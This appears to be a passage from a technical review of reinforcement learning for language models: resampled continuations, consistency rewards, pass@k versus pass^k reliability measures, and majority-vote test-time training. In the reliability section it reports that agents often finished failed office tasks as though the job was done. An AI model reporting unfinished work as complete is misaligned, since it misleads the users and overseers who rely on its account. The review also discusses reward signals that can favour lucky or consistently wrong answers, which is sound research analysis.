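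Two continuations may work nearly as well as more, with less compute. For Nemotron, the average over the three AIMEs was 90.8% with GRPO, which Qian and colleagues treat as the case of a single continuation. It was 92.9% with two, 92.8% with four, 93.8% with eight and 93.2% with 16. The averages for two to 16 continuations differ by less than one problem out of 90.

### Rewarding short rollouts more safely

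Rewarding short rollouts is risky partly because the correct ones are often lucky. Qian and colleagues changed an existing length penalty to take the continuations into account. Only rollouts with a positive advantage under the new scoring are eligible for a bonus, and those shorter than the average eligible rollout get it. Long rollouts get no penalty. A lucky 3,000-token guess would usually fail in most of its continuations, so it would miss the bonus.

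For Nemotron, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length than GRPO with a length penalty, over the range of lengths it reached. Every double-rollout checkpoint averaged at least 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, while GRPO got below 15,000 with lower accuracy. Training also stabilized instead of drifting towards short, inaccurate answers, though no run lasted more than 80 steps.

A positive advantage only means that a rollout did better than its group, although Qian and colleagues describe the eligible rollouts as reliably correct. On a problem where the group's average is 0.1, a prefix with two correct continuations out of eight is eligible. The largest bonus they tried was 3 for each standard deviation below the average length, while the reward for correctness is never more than 1. So the bonus could still favour short guesses on the hardest problems.

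### Scoring agreement among the endings

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, used new endings to discourage guessing on multiple-choice questions about images. Their method, Self-Consistency Sampling, cuts a rollout and samples several endings, adding a little random noise to the image each time. If N endings give d different answers, the rollout earns a bonus of

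c(N − d)/N

where c sets the size of the bonus. The original answer still earns its usual reward from the answer key.

The bonus itself doesn't depend on the answer key. With four endings, a rollout earns 0.75c if they all agree, even if their shared answer is wrong. Double rollout would give nothing in that case.

Self-Consistency Sampling raised the average accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six benchmarks by 0.9 to 7.7 points, depending on the training algorithm. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, gained the most, rising from 57.8% to 65.5%. GRPO started higher, at 63.6%, and reached 64.5%, so much of RLOO's gain may reflect an unusually weak baseline. With RLOO, new endings alone added 5.2 points and image noise alone added 5.0. Training took 38% longer with the method.

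Wang and colleagues also checked by hand the reasoning behind 600 right answers from each model, 100 per benchmark. The reasoning was flawed in 25.0% of the original model's answers and 21.2% of those given after training with the bonus. If training had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Two language models that judged the same answers found similar declines.

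### Training on the endings themselves

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) trains on new endings instead of using them to score the prefix. The policy writes its reasoning as a series of separate thoughts. When a rollout fails, the model rereads it to find the first wrong thought. The algorithm samples four new endings from just before that thought and compares them with one another using GRPO's formula. It updates only the tokens after the reset, so the shared prefix gets no credit or blame. Another four rollouts start from the prompt as usual.

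The method depends on resetting to a place where the policy could do better. In an idealized version, Samanta and colleagues suppose that an oracle can identify such places and that the policy reaches them with probability q. Resetting only there multiplies the guaranteed gain per update by 1/q and reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/q². If q is 0.1, the guaranteed gain is ten times larger and the method needs a hundredth as many samples.

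They trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. Resetting to the thought the model had named gave the best result on seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and six for OLMo-3-7B. Resetting to a random thought did about as well as GRPO. In a separate programming test, resetting to the named thought reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than random resets or GRPO.

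Oddly, though, Qwen did not improve on test problems from the same olympiad collection as its training data, scoring 26.0% before training and 25.5% after. On physics questions, its score rose from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs. Better reasoning could explain this, but so could something simpler, such as learning to present answers in the expected format.

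OLMo was also only moderately good at finding its own mistakes. Samanta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 locate the first error in failed programming solutions, and about half of OLMo's resets were at or before that point. At least one of the four new endings was correct in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the prefix still contained the error.

### When the answer is already in the prefix

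Sampling new endings can only reveal a guess made after the cut. If the policy guesses halfway through its trace and the cut comes later, all eight continuations will probably repeat the guess, and the rollout will get the same reward as before.

Yang and colleagues explain this limit mathematically. V is a martingale, so its expected value after the next step equals its current value. They prove that the squared changes in V along a rollout add up, on average, to p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Once V is close to 0 or 1, almost no credit remains for later steps. Their method therefore samples mostly from prefixes where the outcome is still uncertain. It averaged 48.1% in the comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, three points more than DAPO with matched compute.

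Qian and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the cut point. Keeping 99% of the trace gave Nemotron an average of 91.4% on the three AIMEs, slightly above GRPO's 90.8%, because the prefix often contained the final answer. Keeping 50%, 75% and 90% gave 93.3%, 92.6% and 93.8% respectively, so the exact cut point matters little within that range.

Cutting too early is worse. Keeping 25% or less of each rollout left the model less accurate than when it started. With nothing kept, all 16 prefixes are just the prompt, so their averages differ only by chance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these differences into full-sized advantages.

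Self-Consistency Sampling gives a policy an incentive to state its guesses earlier, because an early guess makes the endings agree and earns the bonus even if it is wrong. Double rollout gives it no such incentive on average, because a guess that is right a quarter of the time earns an average reward of 0.25 wherever it appears.

### Reliable but wrong reasoning

Sampling new endings also can't detect a flawed argument that keeps leading to the right answer. In the earlier prism problem, the model got the correct answer, 32, by taking an eighth of a meaningless area of 256. If the prefix already contains the 256 and the plan to divide by eight, nearly every continuation will reach 32, and double rollout would give the rollout full marks. Double rollout can also miss systematic verifier errors, which can recur in all eight continuations.

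The opposite error is also possible. Some prefixes contain a mistake that the policy would correct if it had enough tokens to start again. After a 3,000-token trace on a mathematics problem, each continuation is limited to 1,300 tokens, which may not be enough for a second attempt. The estimate then measures whether the policy can finish quickly from this point, rather than whether it can finish at all.

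### Whether the same text restores the same state

Feeding a prefix back into the model only approximately restores the state the model was in when it wrote that prefix, though all these methods assume the state is the same. While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for each token. Feeding the text back in recomputes those results in larger batches, which causes the same kind of small rounding differences as changes in server load.

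Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how feeding the text back into the model, instead of resuming from stored results, affects estimates of how much a single token matters. Each estimate compares the average reward of endings that follow the original token with that of endings that follow the runner-up. Matteson chose tokens where the model had nearly picked the runner-up, and used the same random seeds throughout. In the main test, feeding the text back in changed whether the estimate was positive, negative or zero in 33.8% of cases, but resuming twice from the stored results also gave different answers in 15.1%. All the differences disappeared with software that fixes the order of additions.

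This is probably a minor problem for double rollout. Most of the changes Matteson found were to or from zero, only 3.9% of estimates switched between positive and negative, and the errors averaged about zero. Such errors would add a little noise to an average of eight continuations. The problem is more serious for methods that select individual tokens whose estimates exceed some threshold, because small errors change which tokens qualify.

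Even with perfect arithmetic, restoring the text isn't enough for agents that use tools, because it doesn't restore the external environment, as Zhang points out. If an agent deleted a file near the end of its rollout, a new ending sampled from an earlier point will start with the file already gone.

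## Measuring and rewarding success on every attempt

Sampling new endings shows how often a policy succeeds from a point late in its reasoning, but users usually care more about whether it would succeed again from the start. Two similarly named measures describe this. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k do. Several groups have trained models to maximize pass@k. pass^k is closer to what most users mean by reliability, but it is awkward to use as a training objective.

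### Two measures from one success rate

Suppose that a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. Then pass@1 is simply p, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At a success rate of 60%, pass@8 is above 99.9% and pass^8 is 1.7%. For pass^8 to reach 90%, the success rate has to be about 98.7%.

pass@k suits tasks where something can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can sample eight programs and keep one that passes. An agent that issues refunds has no such luxury, because its first attempt has already moved the money. The benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 for agents of this kind, which talk to users and operate tools.

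Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate both measures from c successes in n attempts. The standard estimators look at every way of choosing k of the n attempts:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repeated evaluations they average out to the true value. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares the second with a simpler "plug-in" estimate, (c/n)^k, which uses the observed success rate in place of p.

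The unbiased and plug-in estimates of pass^8 can differ greatly. With eight successes in ten attempts, the plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. The unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight attempts contains no failure. The unbiased estimate would be 20% with nine successes and 100% with ten.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate pass^8 reliably. If p is 0.8, the unbiased estimate is 2.2% or lower in 62% of evaluations and 100% in another 11%. The plug-in estimate varies almost as much, and it averages 28.7% when the true value is 16.8%, because the eighth power inflates lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones. Eight successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval for p of roughly 44% to 97.5%, which corresponds to a pass^8 between 0.2% and 82%.

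All these formulas assume that attempts on the same task are independent and share the same p. A shared database or a faulty server can break this assumption. Suppose a server fault makes an agent fail every attempt on half of all days, and the agent otherwise always succeeds. Its p is 50%, so the formula gives a pass^8 of 0.4%, but eight attempts made on the same day will all succeed half the time.

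Running more attempts per task also does not make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The standard error of the average success rate was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 attempts as independent, and 7.3 when they allowed for differences between tasks.

### Where current models stand

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 office tasks such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to an application. In each task, the model talks to a simulated user and operates a company's software. It succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state, and for 30 of the tasks its final message must also meet requirements. Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the database.

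The table gives results for seven of the models. The last column is the unbiased estimate of pass^20, which with 20 attempts per task is the share of tasks the model solved every time.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Reported pass^20 | Solved 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% |
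| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

Li and colleagues report the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one is zero for any task with even one failure. A task solved 19 times out of 20 therefore counts as about 0.36 of a success in the reported score and as zero in the last column. Claude Opus 5's reported figure equals its strict share, so it seems to come from the unbiased estimator. Its plug-in score could only be higher, so it would still rank first.

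Models with similar average success rates can differ widely in consistency. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have pass@1 scores one point apart, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and 147 on none, so its outcome never varied on three-quarters of the tasks. The same was true of only a fifth of the tasks for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, while Kimi-K3 ranks first on pass@20.

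Which pattern is better depends on whether the successful attempts can be reliably identified. If they could be, Kimi-K3 would be the better choice, because it failed every attempt on only 31 tasks and so solved at least 116 of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved. But in about 81% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had changed something in the database and then finished as though the job was done, so its behaviour alone would be a poor guide to whether it had succeeded.

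The scores reflect more than the models' own inconsistency. The simulated user's wording varies between attempts, and the benchmark counts technical errors as failures. If 1% of attempts hit such an error, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only 82%.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these causes on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent running on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. To remove sampling randomness from three smaller models, they set the temperature to 0 and used software whose results don't depend on server load. For two models, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but for the third it fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. It stayed well below pass@1 for all three, so the agents still sometimes succeeded and sometimes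 failed on the same task.

Clearer instructions helped more. Rewriting the tasks to state what the script checked raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of its failures therefore came from reasonable readings of ambiguous requests, and a reward for repeated success would penalize those along with real mistakes.

### What each measure does in training

The chain rule shows how training on either measure differs from training on p itself:

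∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

∇ pass^k = k p^(k−1) ∇p

Here ∇p is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises its success rate p on one problem fastest. On a single problem, both gradients point in the same direction as ∇p, because each measure rises only when p rises. They differ only in how much weight they give each problem.

The table compares these weights for k = 4. It includes GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that GRPO therefore effectively maximizes 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p, which gives it a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

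| Success rate p | pass@1 | GRPO | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.048 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.004 | 2.916 |

pass@4 gives the hard problem 512 times the weight of the easy one, while pass^4 gives the easy problem 91 times the weight of the hard one. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 raises pass^4 by less than one percentage point, because four successes in a row remain very unlikely. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 raises it by 34 points. For pass@4, the same two improvements are worth 17 points and 0.01 points.

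The size of ∇p also depends on p. When the policy almost never or almost always solves a problem, a batch of rollouts contains few contrasts between right and wrong answers. Thrampoulidis and colleagues write the ordinary gradient as p(1 − p) times the difference between the average directions for correct and wrong rollouts. Multiplying p(1 − p) by the weights above gives a product that peaks at p = 1/(k + 1) for pass@k and at p = k/(k + 1) for pass^k. With k = 4, pass@k training concentrates on problems that the policy solves about 20% of the time, and pass^k training on those it solves about 80% of the time.

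### Why training on pass@k can lower pass@1

Training on pass@k can reduce pass@1, even if every problem's gradient points the same way under both objectives. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training code-writing models on pass@k raised pass@k but lowered pass@1. The paper's explanation is that all problems share one set of parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another.

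In a batch with one hard problem at p = 0.2 and four easy ones at p = 0.9, an update might raise the success rate on the hard problem by two points and lower it on each easy problem by one. Average pass@1 would fall by 0.4 points. But the weights in the table imply that average pass@4 would rise by about 0.8 points, so training on pass@4 would favour this update.

Barakat and colleagues give a general condition for when pass@k and pass@1 conflict as training objectives. They score each problem by the inner product of its gradient with the average pass@1 gradient, which is negative when improving that problem tends to lower the average. With p as the model's success rate on a problem, the objectives conflict when the average of these scores, weighted by k(1 − p)^(k−1), is negative. Hard problems therefore contribute to the conflict only if improving them tends to lower average pass@1. A larger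 k can make conflict more likely by shifting more weight onto them.

The same reasoning should apply in reverse to pass^k. Training on it could make a model worse at several hard problems in order to perfect an easy one. In the example, though, the update would lower pass^4 by about 2.3 points, so training on pass^4 would discourage it.

### Training directly on pass^k

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several methods that train directly on pass@k and says their main aim is to keep a model's answers diverse so that it continues to explore. A search found no published work that trains directly on pass^k. The methods that Thrampoulidis and colleagues catalogue all target either single attempts or pass@k.

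GRPO can be adapted mathematically to reward success on every attempt. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to train on any smooth function F of the success rate by multiplying GRPO's advantages by F′(p̂)√(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the share of correct rollouts in the group. For pass^4, F(p̂) is p̂⁴, so F′(p̂) is 4p̂³.

In the restaurant bill example, two of eight rollouts were right, and GRPO gave each right one an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The recipe shrinks these to +0.05 and −0.02. If seven of the eight were right, GRPO's advantages of +0.38 and −2.65 would shrink only slightly, to +0.33 and −2.34. Training would then penalize the one failure on the nearly solved problem about 50 times as strongly as it rewarded each success on the harder one. A stricter version, which rewards a set of four rollouts only when all four are right, would give no reward on a problem with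 fewer than four correct rollouts.

This emphasis on rare failures makes pass^k unusually sensitive to verifier errors. If the policy solves a problem 98% of the time and the checker wrongly rejects 10.4% of right answers, like the rule-based one that Gupta and Joshi describe, about 84% of the rollouts marked as failures would actually be correct. pass^k training gives such problems some of its largest weights, so much of the training would teach the policy to avoid answer formats that the checker wrongly rejects.

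Ordinary training alone may also improve reliability enough. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 separate Thinkingbox tasks, which raised its pass@1 on the benchmark from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after this training and found no statistically significant change in pass@5 or pass@20, while the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

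It did so even though Li and colleagues had left out tasks that the model seemed to solve at least 90% of the time, which would get much of the weight under pass^k. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks but fell on 126. Some of these changes will be due to chance.

Pass^k is probably more useful late in training, once a policy solves most of its problems most of the time. Before that, it would give little weight to the problems where the policy has the most room to improve.

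### Being right when the question changes

A high pass^k shows only that the policy succeeds repeatedly on one exact prompt. If the correct option in a multiple-choice question is C, a policy that always picks C has a perfect pass^k on that question for every k. Resampling can't expose this, but moving the correct answer to another position would.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, turn this test into a reward called ACRE. They train a model on multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The policy first writes its reasoning and an answer. The algorithm then shuffles the options, feeds the same reasoning back and asks for a second answer. On top of the usual reward for the first answer, the rollout earns a bonus:

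| The two answers | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.9 |
| The same wrong option | 0.3 |
| Two different wrong options | 0 |

A rollout with sound reasoning but a wrong first answer can recover most of the bonus, much as it can under double rollout. The second answer needs only a few tokens, so training time rose only from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours.

Starting from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model trained with ACRE averaged 63.7% on three video benchmarks, compared with 61.5% for GRPO, and 59.8% on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.3%. On the video benchmark MMVU, the model kept its answer after shuffling on 74.6% of questions with ACRE, compared with 49.8% with GRPO. On the other two video benchmarks, this share was only 4.0 and 6.9 points higher with ACRE.

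The accuracy gain on video is probably smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues chose the bonus values by comparing scores on MMVU, the benchmark with the largest improvement, from 60.8% to 65.6%. The gains on the other two video benchmarks were 0.3 and 1.5 points.

The reward values are also odd. Reducing the bonus for one right answer from 0.9 to 0.8 lowered MMVU accuracy by nearly two points, and raising it to 1 lowered accuracy by about one. Agreement on a wrong answer earned a reward of 0.3 because the score was lower with a reward of 0 (64.3%) and lower still with 0.5 (62.9%). Huang and colleagues suggest that a small reward for agreement stabilizes training, but the differences are so small and irregular that they could also be due to chance.

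It is also unclear how much of the gain in consistency reflects better reasoning. The reasoning often ends with a sentence such as "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C refers to a different option, so a model that follows its own conclusion will seem inconsistent. Before reinforcement learning, the model kept its answer on only 5.9% of questions in one benchmark, far less often than we would expect if it had ignored its reasoning and guessed. ACRE may partly have taught the model to name the content of its answer instead of the letter. That habit is useful, but a lucky guess stated in words would also stay the same after shuffling.

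### One method for six questions

Changing the facts of a question, which shuffling does not do, tests whether the method was right. In the earlier prism problem, the model reached the correct volume by taking an eighth of a meaningless area. If the bound were 12 instead of 8, the true volume would be 108, but the same flawed steps would give 72, because a volume grows with the cube of the bound and an area with its square. One altered question would therefore reveal an error that new endings can miss.

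*CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) builds this test into training by grouping each question with five others that need the same reasoning. One group includes "Are Control Room and Meeting Resistance both documentary films that involve Iraq?" and a matching question about Super Size Me, Amy and America. The policy receives only a template with placeholders for the films, the type of film and the country. It writes a short program that breaks the question into simple lookups, such as whether a film is a documentary. The algorithm runs the program on all six questions, and a second model answers the lookups.

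The reward has three parts. The program earns 0.2 for each of the six questions it answers correctly, for a maximum of 1.2. It gains another 0.6 if it contains several lookups and loses 0.6 if it contains none. The second model is supposed to refuse any lookup that amounts to asking the whole question, and the program loses 0.1 for each question on which the model refuses one. In a stricter version, correct answers earn nothing unless the program gets at least four of the six right.

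The table gives the share of groups in which programs answered at least five of the six questions correctly. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, and each benchmark had 500 groups.

| Training | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 22.6% | 20.6% | 6.8% | 27.2% |
| Imitating 500 correct programs | 14.4% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 6.2% | 27.8% |
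| Reward for each correct answer | 20.8% | 30.6% | 28.4% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| Reward only from four correct answers | 22.0% | 30.0% | 28.8% | 7.8% | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning on groups helped considerably on the first three benchmarks and little on the other two. The threshold changed these scores by at most 1.2 points, or at most 2.0 when four correct answers were enough to count, well within the margins of error. Running one program on six questions already favours general methods, since a program that succeeds on only one question receives little accuracy reward under either version.

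Even the best version of CC-Learn got at least four of six right only 16.0% of the time on StrategyQA, whereas random guessing would do so about 34% of the time because the questions are yes-or-no. Many programs therefore probably failed for mechanical reasons, such as a refused lookup. The results also depend on the second model's knowledge, because a correct program will give a wrong answer if a lookup returns a false fact.

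An altered question needs its own correct answer. That answer follows automatically from shuffling the options or changing a number in a formula, but not from changing the films in a question. Ye and colleagues had one language model write the new questions and checked the answers by comparing three models, and people reviewed some of the results. The answer key for most of their training questions therefore depends partly on agreement among models.

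## Rewarding agreement when there is no answer key

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), Zuo and colleagues replaced the verifier with a majority vote. The method trains the policy on the test questions, without their answers.

### The majority-vote reward

For each question, one round of TTRL works as follows:

1. The policy samples 64 rollouts.
2. A program extracts the final answer aᵢ from each rollout.
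3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which stands in for the correct answer.
4. The algorithm keeps 32 of the rollouts and gives each one a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

In symbols, the pseudo-label ŷ and the reward rᵢ are

ŷ = the answer a that maximizes Σ 1[aᵢ = a]

rᵢ = 1[aᵢ = ŷ]

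where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The updated policy votes again the next time the question comes up, so the pseudo-label can change during training. Training runs for more rounds on smaller benchmarks, with 10 for the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 80 for the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Huang and colleagues' 2022 method voted only once, with the original model.

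### The original results

Zuo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one benchmark at a time. The table gives single-attempt accuracy before and after training for five of their models. AMC is a US school competition, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
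| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Training also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples on MATH-500, from 66.4% to 85.2%. A single attempt by the trained model was right 83.4% of the time, 17 points more than the original vote. If TTRL had only taught the policy to repeat its original majority answers, accuracy would have stopped at about 66%. Zuo and colleagues attribute the further gain to repeated voting, because a better policy produces better labels. Training on one benchmark also raised the model's scores on the others.

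The ceiling for TTRL is training on the same questions with their real answers. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL came close to this ceiling for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with other models on 370 of the MATH-500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 69.6% when trained with majority votes and 70.9% with real answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 83.7% with real answers, but after majority-vote training it failed to solve a third of the problems even in 32 attempts, so its single-attempt accuracy was at most 67%.

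Part of the gain on MATH-500 seems to have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split the benchmark by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems, 36.3% of the middle level and 22.3% of the hardest. If mathematics had been its only difficulty, it would have done best on the easiest problems. Its responses to these averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose to 39.2%. Many of the early failures were probably long responses that never stated a usable answer, and a reward for matching the majority also teaches the model to state one.

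### Right rewards from a wrong vote

The vote is often wrong on hard questions, but most of the rewards can still be right. Suppose two of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, one gives the correct answer, and the other five give five different wrong answers. The shared wrong answer becomes the label. The five different wrong answers each get 0, as they would with an answer key, so five of the eight rewards are right. The other three are wrong, since both rollouts with the shared answer get 1 and the correct one gets 0.

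Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, the share of right rewards is

1 − w − p

where w is the share of rollouts that give the wrong label and p is the share that are correct. Both are small when a model rarely succeeds and its mistakes are scattered. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, its vote was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of its rewards were right. The most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of its answers.

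That 92% is only about 5 points better than giving every rollout a reward of 0, which would have been right about 87% of the time because the model solved about 13% of these problems per attempt, and would have taught the policy nothing. In the example with eight rollouts, GRPO gives the two matching rollouts, which are both wrong, an advantage of +1.73 each, and gives the other six, including the correct one, −0.58 each. An update can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction even when most of the rewards are right.

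Shen and colleagues checked the rewards throughout a TTRL run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. About 94.7% were correct at the start and 94.2% at the end, so the rewards did not become more reliable as the model improved. In the last part of the run, 82% of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

The effect disappears when most of the wrong rollouts give the same answer. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four contain other errors. Rewarding the majority answer gives only those four the right reward. GRPO then assigns an advantage of +0.88 to each of the 18 wrong rollouts and −1.13 to each of the ten correct ones.

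### Two ways for a vote to be wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The first, population-majority bias, occurs when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. The second, finite-rollout variation, occurs when the most likely answer loses the vote by chance because the sample is small.

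They work with the simplest case, a question with only two possible answers. Let p be the probability that a rollout is correct, and let B be 1 if p is below one half and 0 if it is above. Let V be the probability that a vote among m rollouts disagrees with the policy's most likely answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

This equals V when the policy favours the right answer and 1 − V when it favours the wrong one. Chance variation shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows:

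V ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

With p = 0.6, the majority vote gives the right label 68% of the time with five samples and about 88% of the time with 33. With p = 0.4, it is right 32% of the time with five samples but only 12% of the time with 33. If the policy usually gives the same wrong answer, taking more samples therefore makes the right label less likely.

The bound is loose when the vote is close. With p = 0.6 and 33 samples, it allows an error rate of up to 52%, over four times the actual rate.

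Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of a model trained on such labels. Apart from terms for how well the model fits its training data and how much data there is, the limit is

α + exp(−2mγ²)

where α is the share of questions on which the policy favours the wrong answer and γ is the smallest distance between p and one half on any question. Neither more rollouts nor more questions reduce α. The proof covers direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and it holds the voting policy fixed for each update. Over a whole run α can change, and that is how TTRL can beat its original vote.

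Most real questions have more than two possible answers, and one answer's small lead over the others can still take many samples to detect. If the policy gives the right answer 17% of the time and its most common wrong answer 10% of the time, the wrong answer will tie or beat the right one in about one in six votes, even with 64 samples per vote.

Wang and colleagues also ran TTRL on five instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks, and reported results from the last checkpoint of each run instead of the best one. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 runs and fell in four, and the other three collapsed. On MATH-500, the four Qwen models gained between 4.7 and 11.6 points. The Qwen2.5 models in Zuo and colleagues' main experiments gained 20 to 40 points, but they were base models, which had more to learn about how to present an answer.

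The scores also suggest that the trained models' answers had become uniform. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, four of the five models had scores that, averaged over 32 attempts, match a whole number of solved problems (one, four, five and six). We would expect this if each model solved a given problem either on every attempt or on none.

### Partial credit for smaller groups

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a majority vote discards everything about the answers except which one came first. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, keep more of this information. Their method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), sorts the G rollouts for a question into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each rollout by the size of its cluster:

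rᵢ = |cluster of rollout i| / G

Suppose four of eight rollouts for the restaurant bill end in 96, three in the correct answer of 108, and one in 120. The table compares the two rewards and the advantages GRPO computes from them.

| Answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.500 | +0.77 |
| 108 (correct) | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.375 | −0.26 |
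| 120 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −2.32 |

The correct answer is a close second here, so EMPO penalizes it much less, but EMPO still favours 96. The average reward in a group is the sum of the squared cluster shares, which is the chance that two rollouts drawn from the group (with replacement) agree. Maximizing this average concentrates the policy's answers, as majority voting does.

To limit this, EMPO skips questions whose answers are too scattered or already nearly unanimous. It measures scatter by semantic entropy, −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ, where qⱼ is the share of rollouts in cluster j. For mathematics, simple text rules can cluster the answers. For free-form answers, a small language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing, so EMPO can handle questions where exact matching would fail.

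Zhang and colleagues kept their training and test questions separate. After EMPO training on 20,000 problems without answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 30.7%. GRPO with the answer key reached 46.8%. EMPO's lead comes entirely from one benchmark of 40 problems, where it solved three more than GRPO. GRPO averaged slightly higher on the other four.

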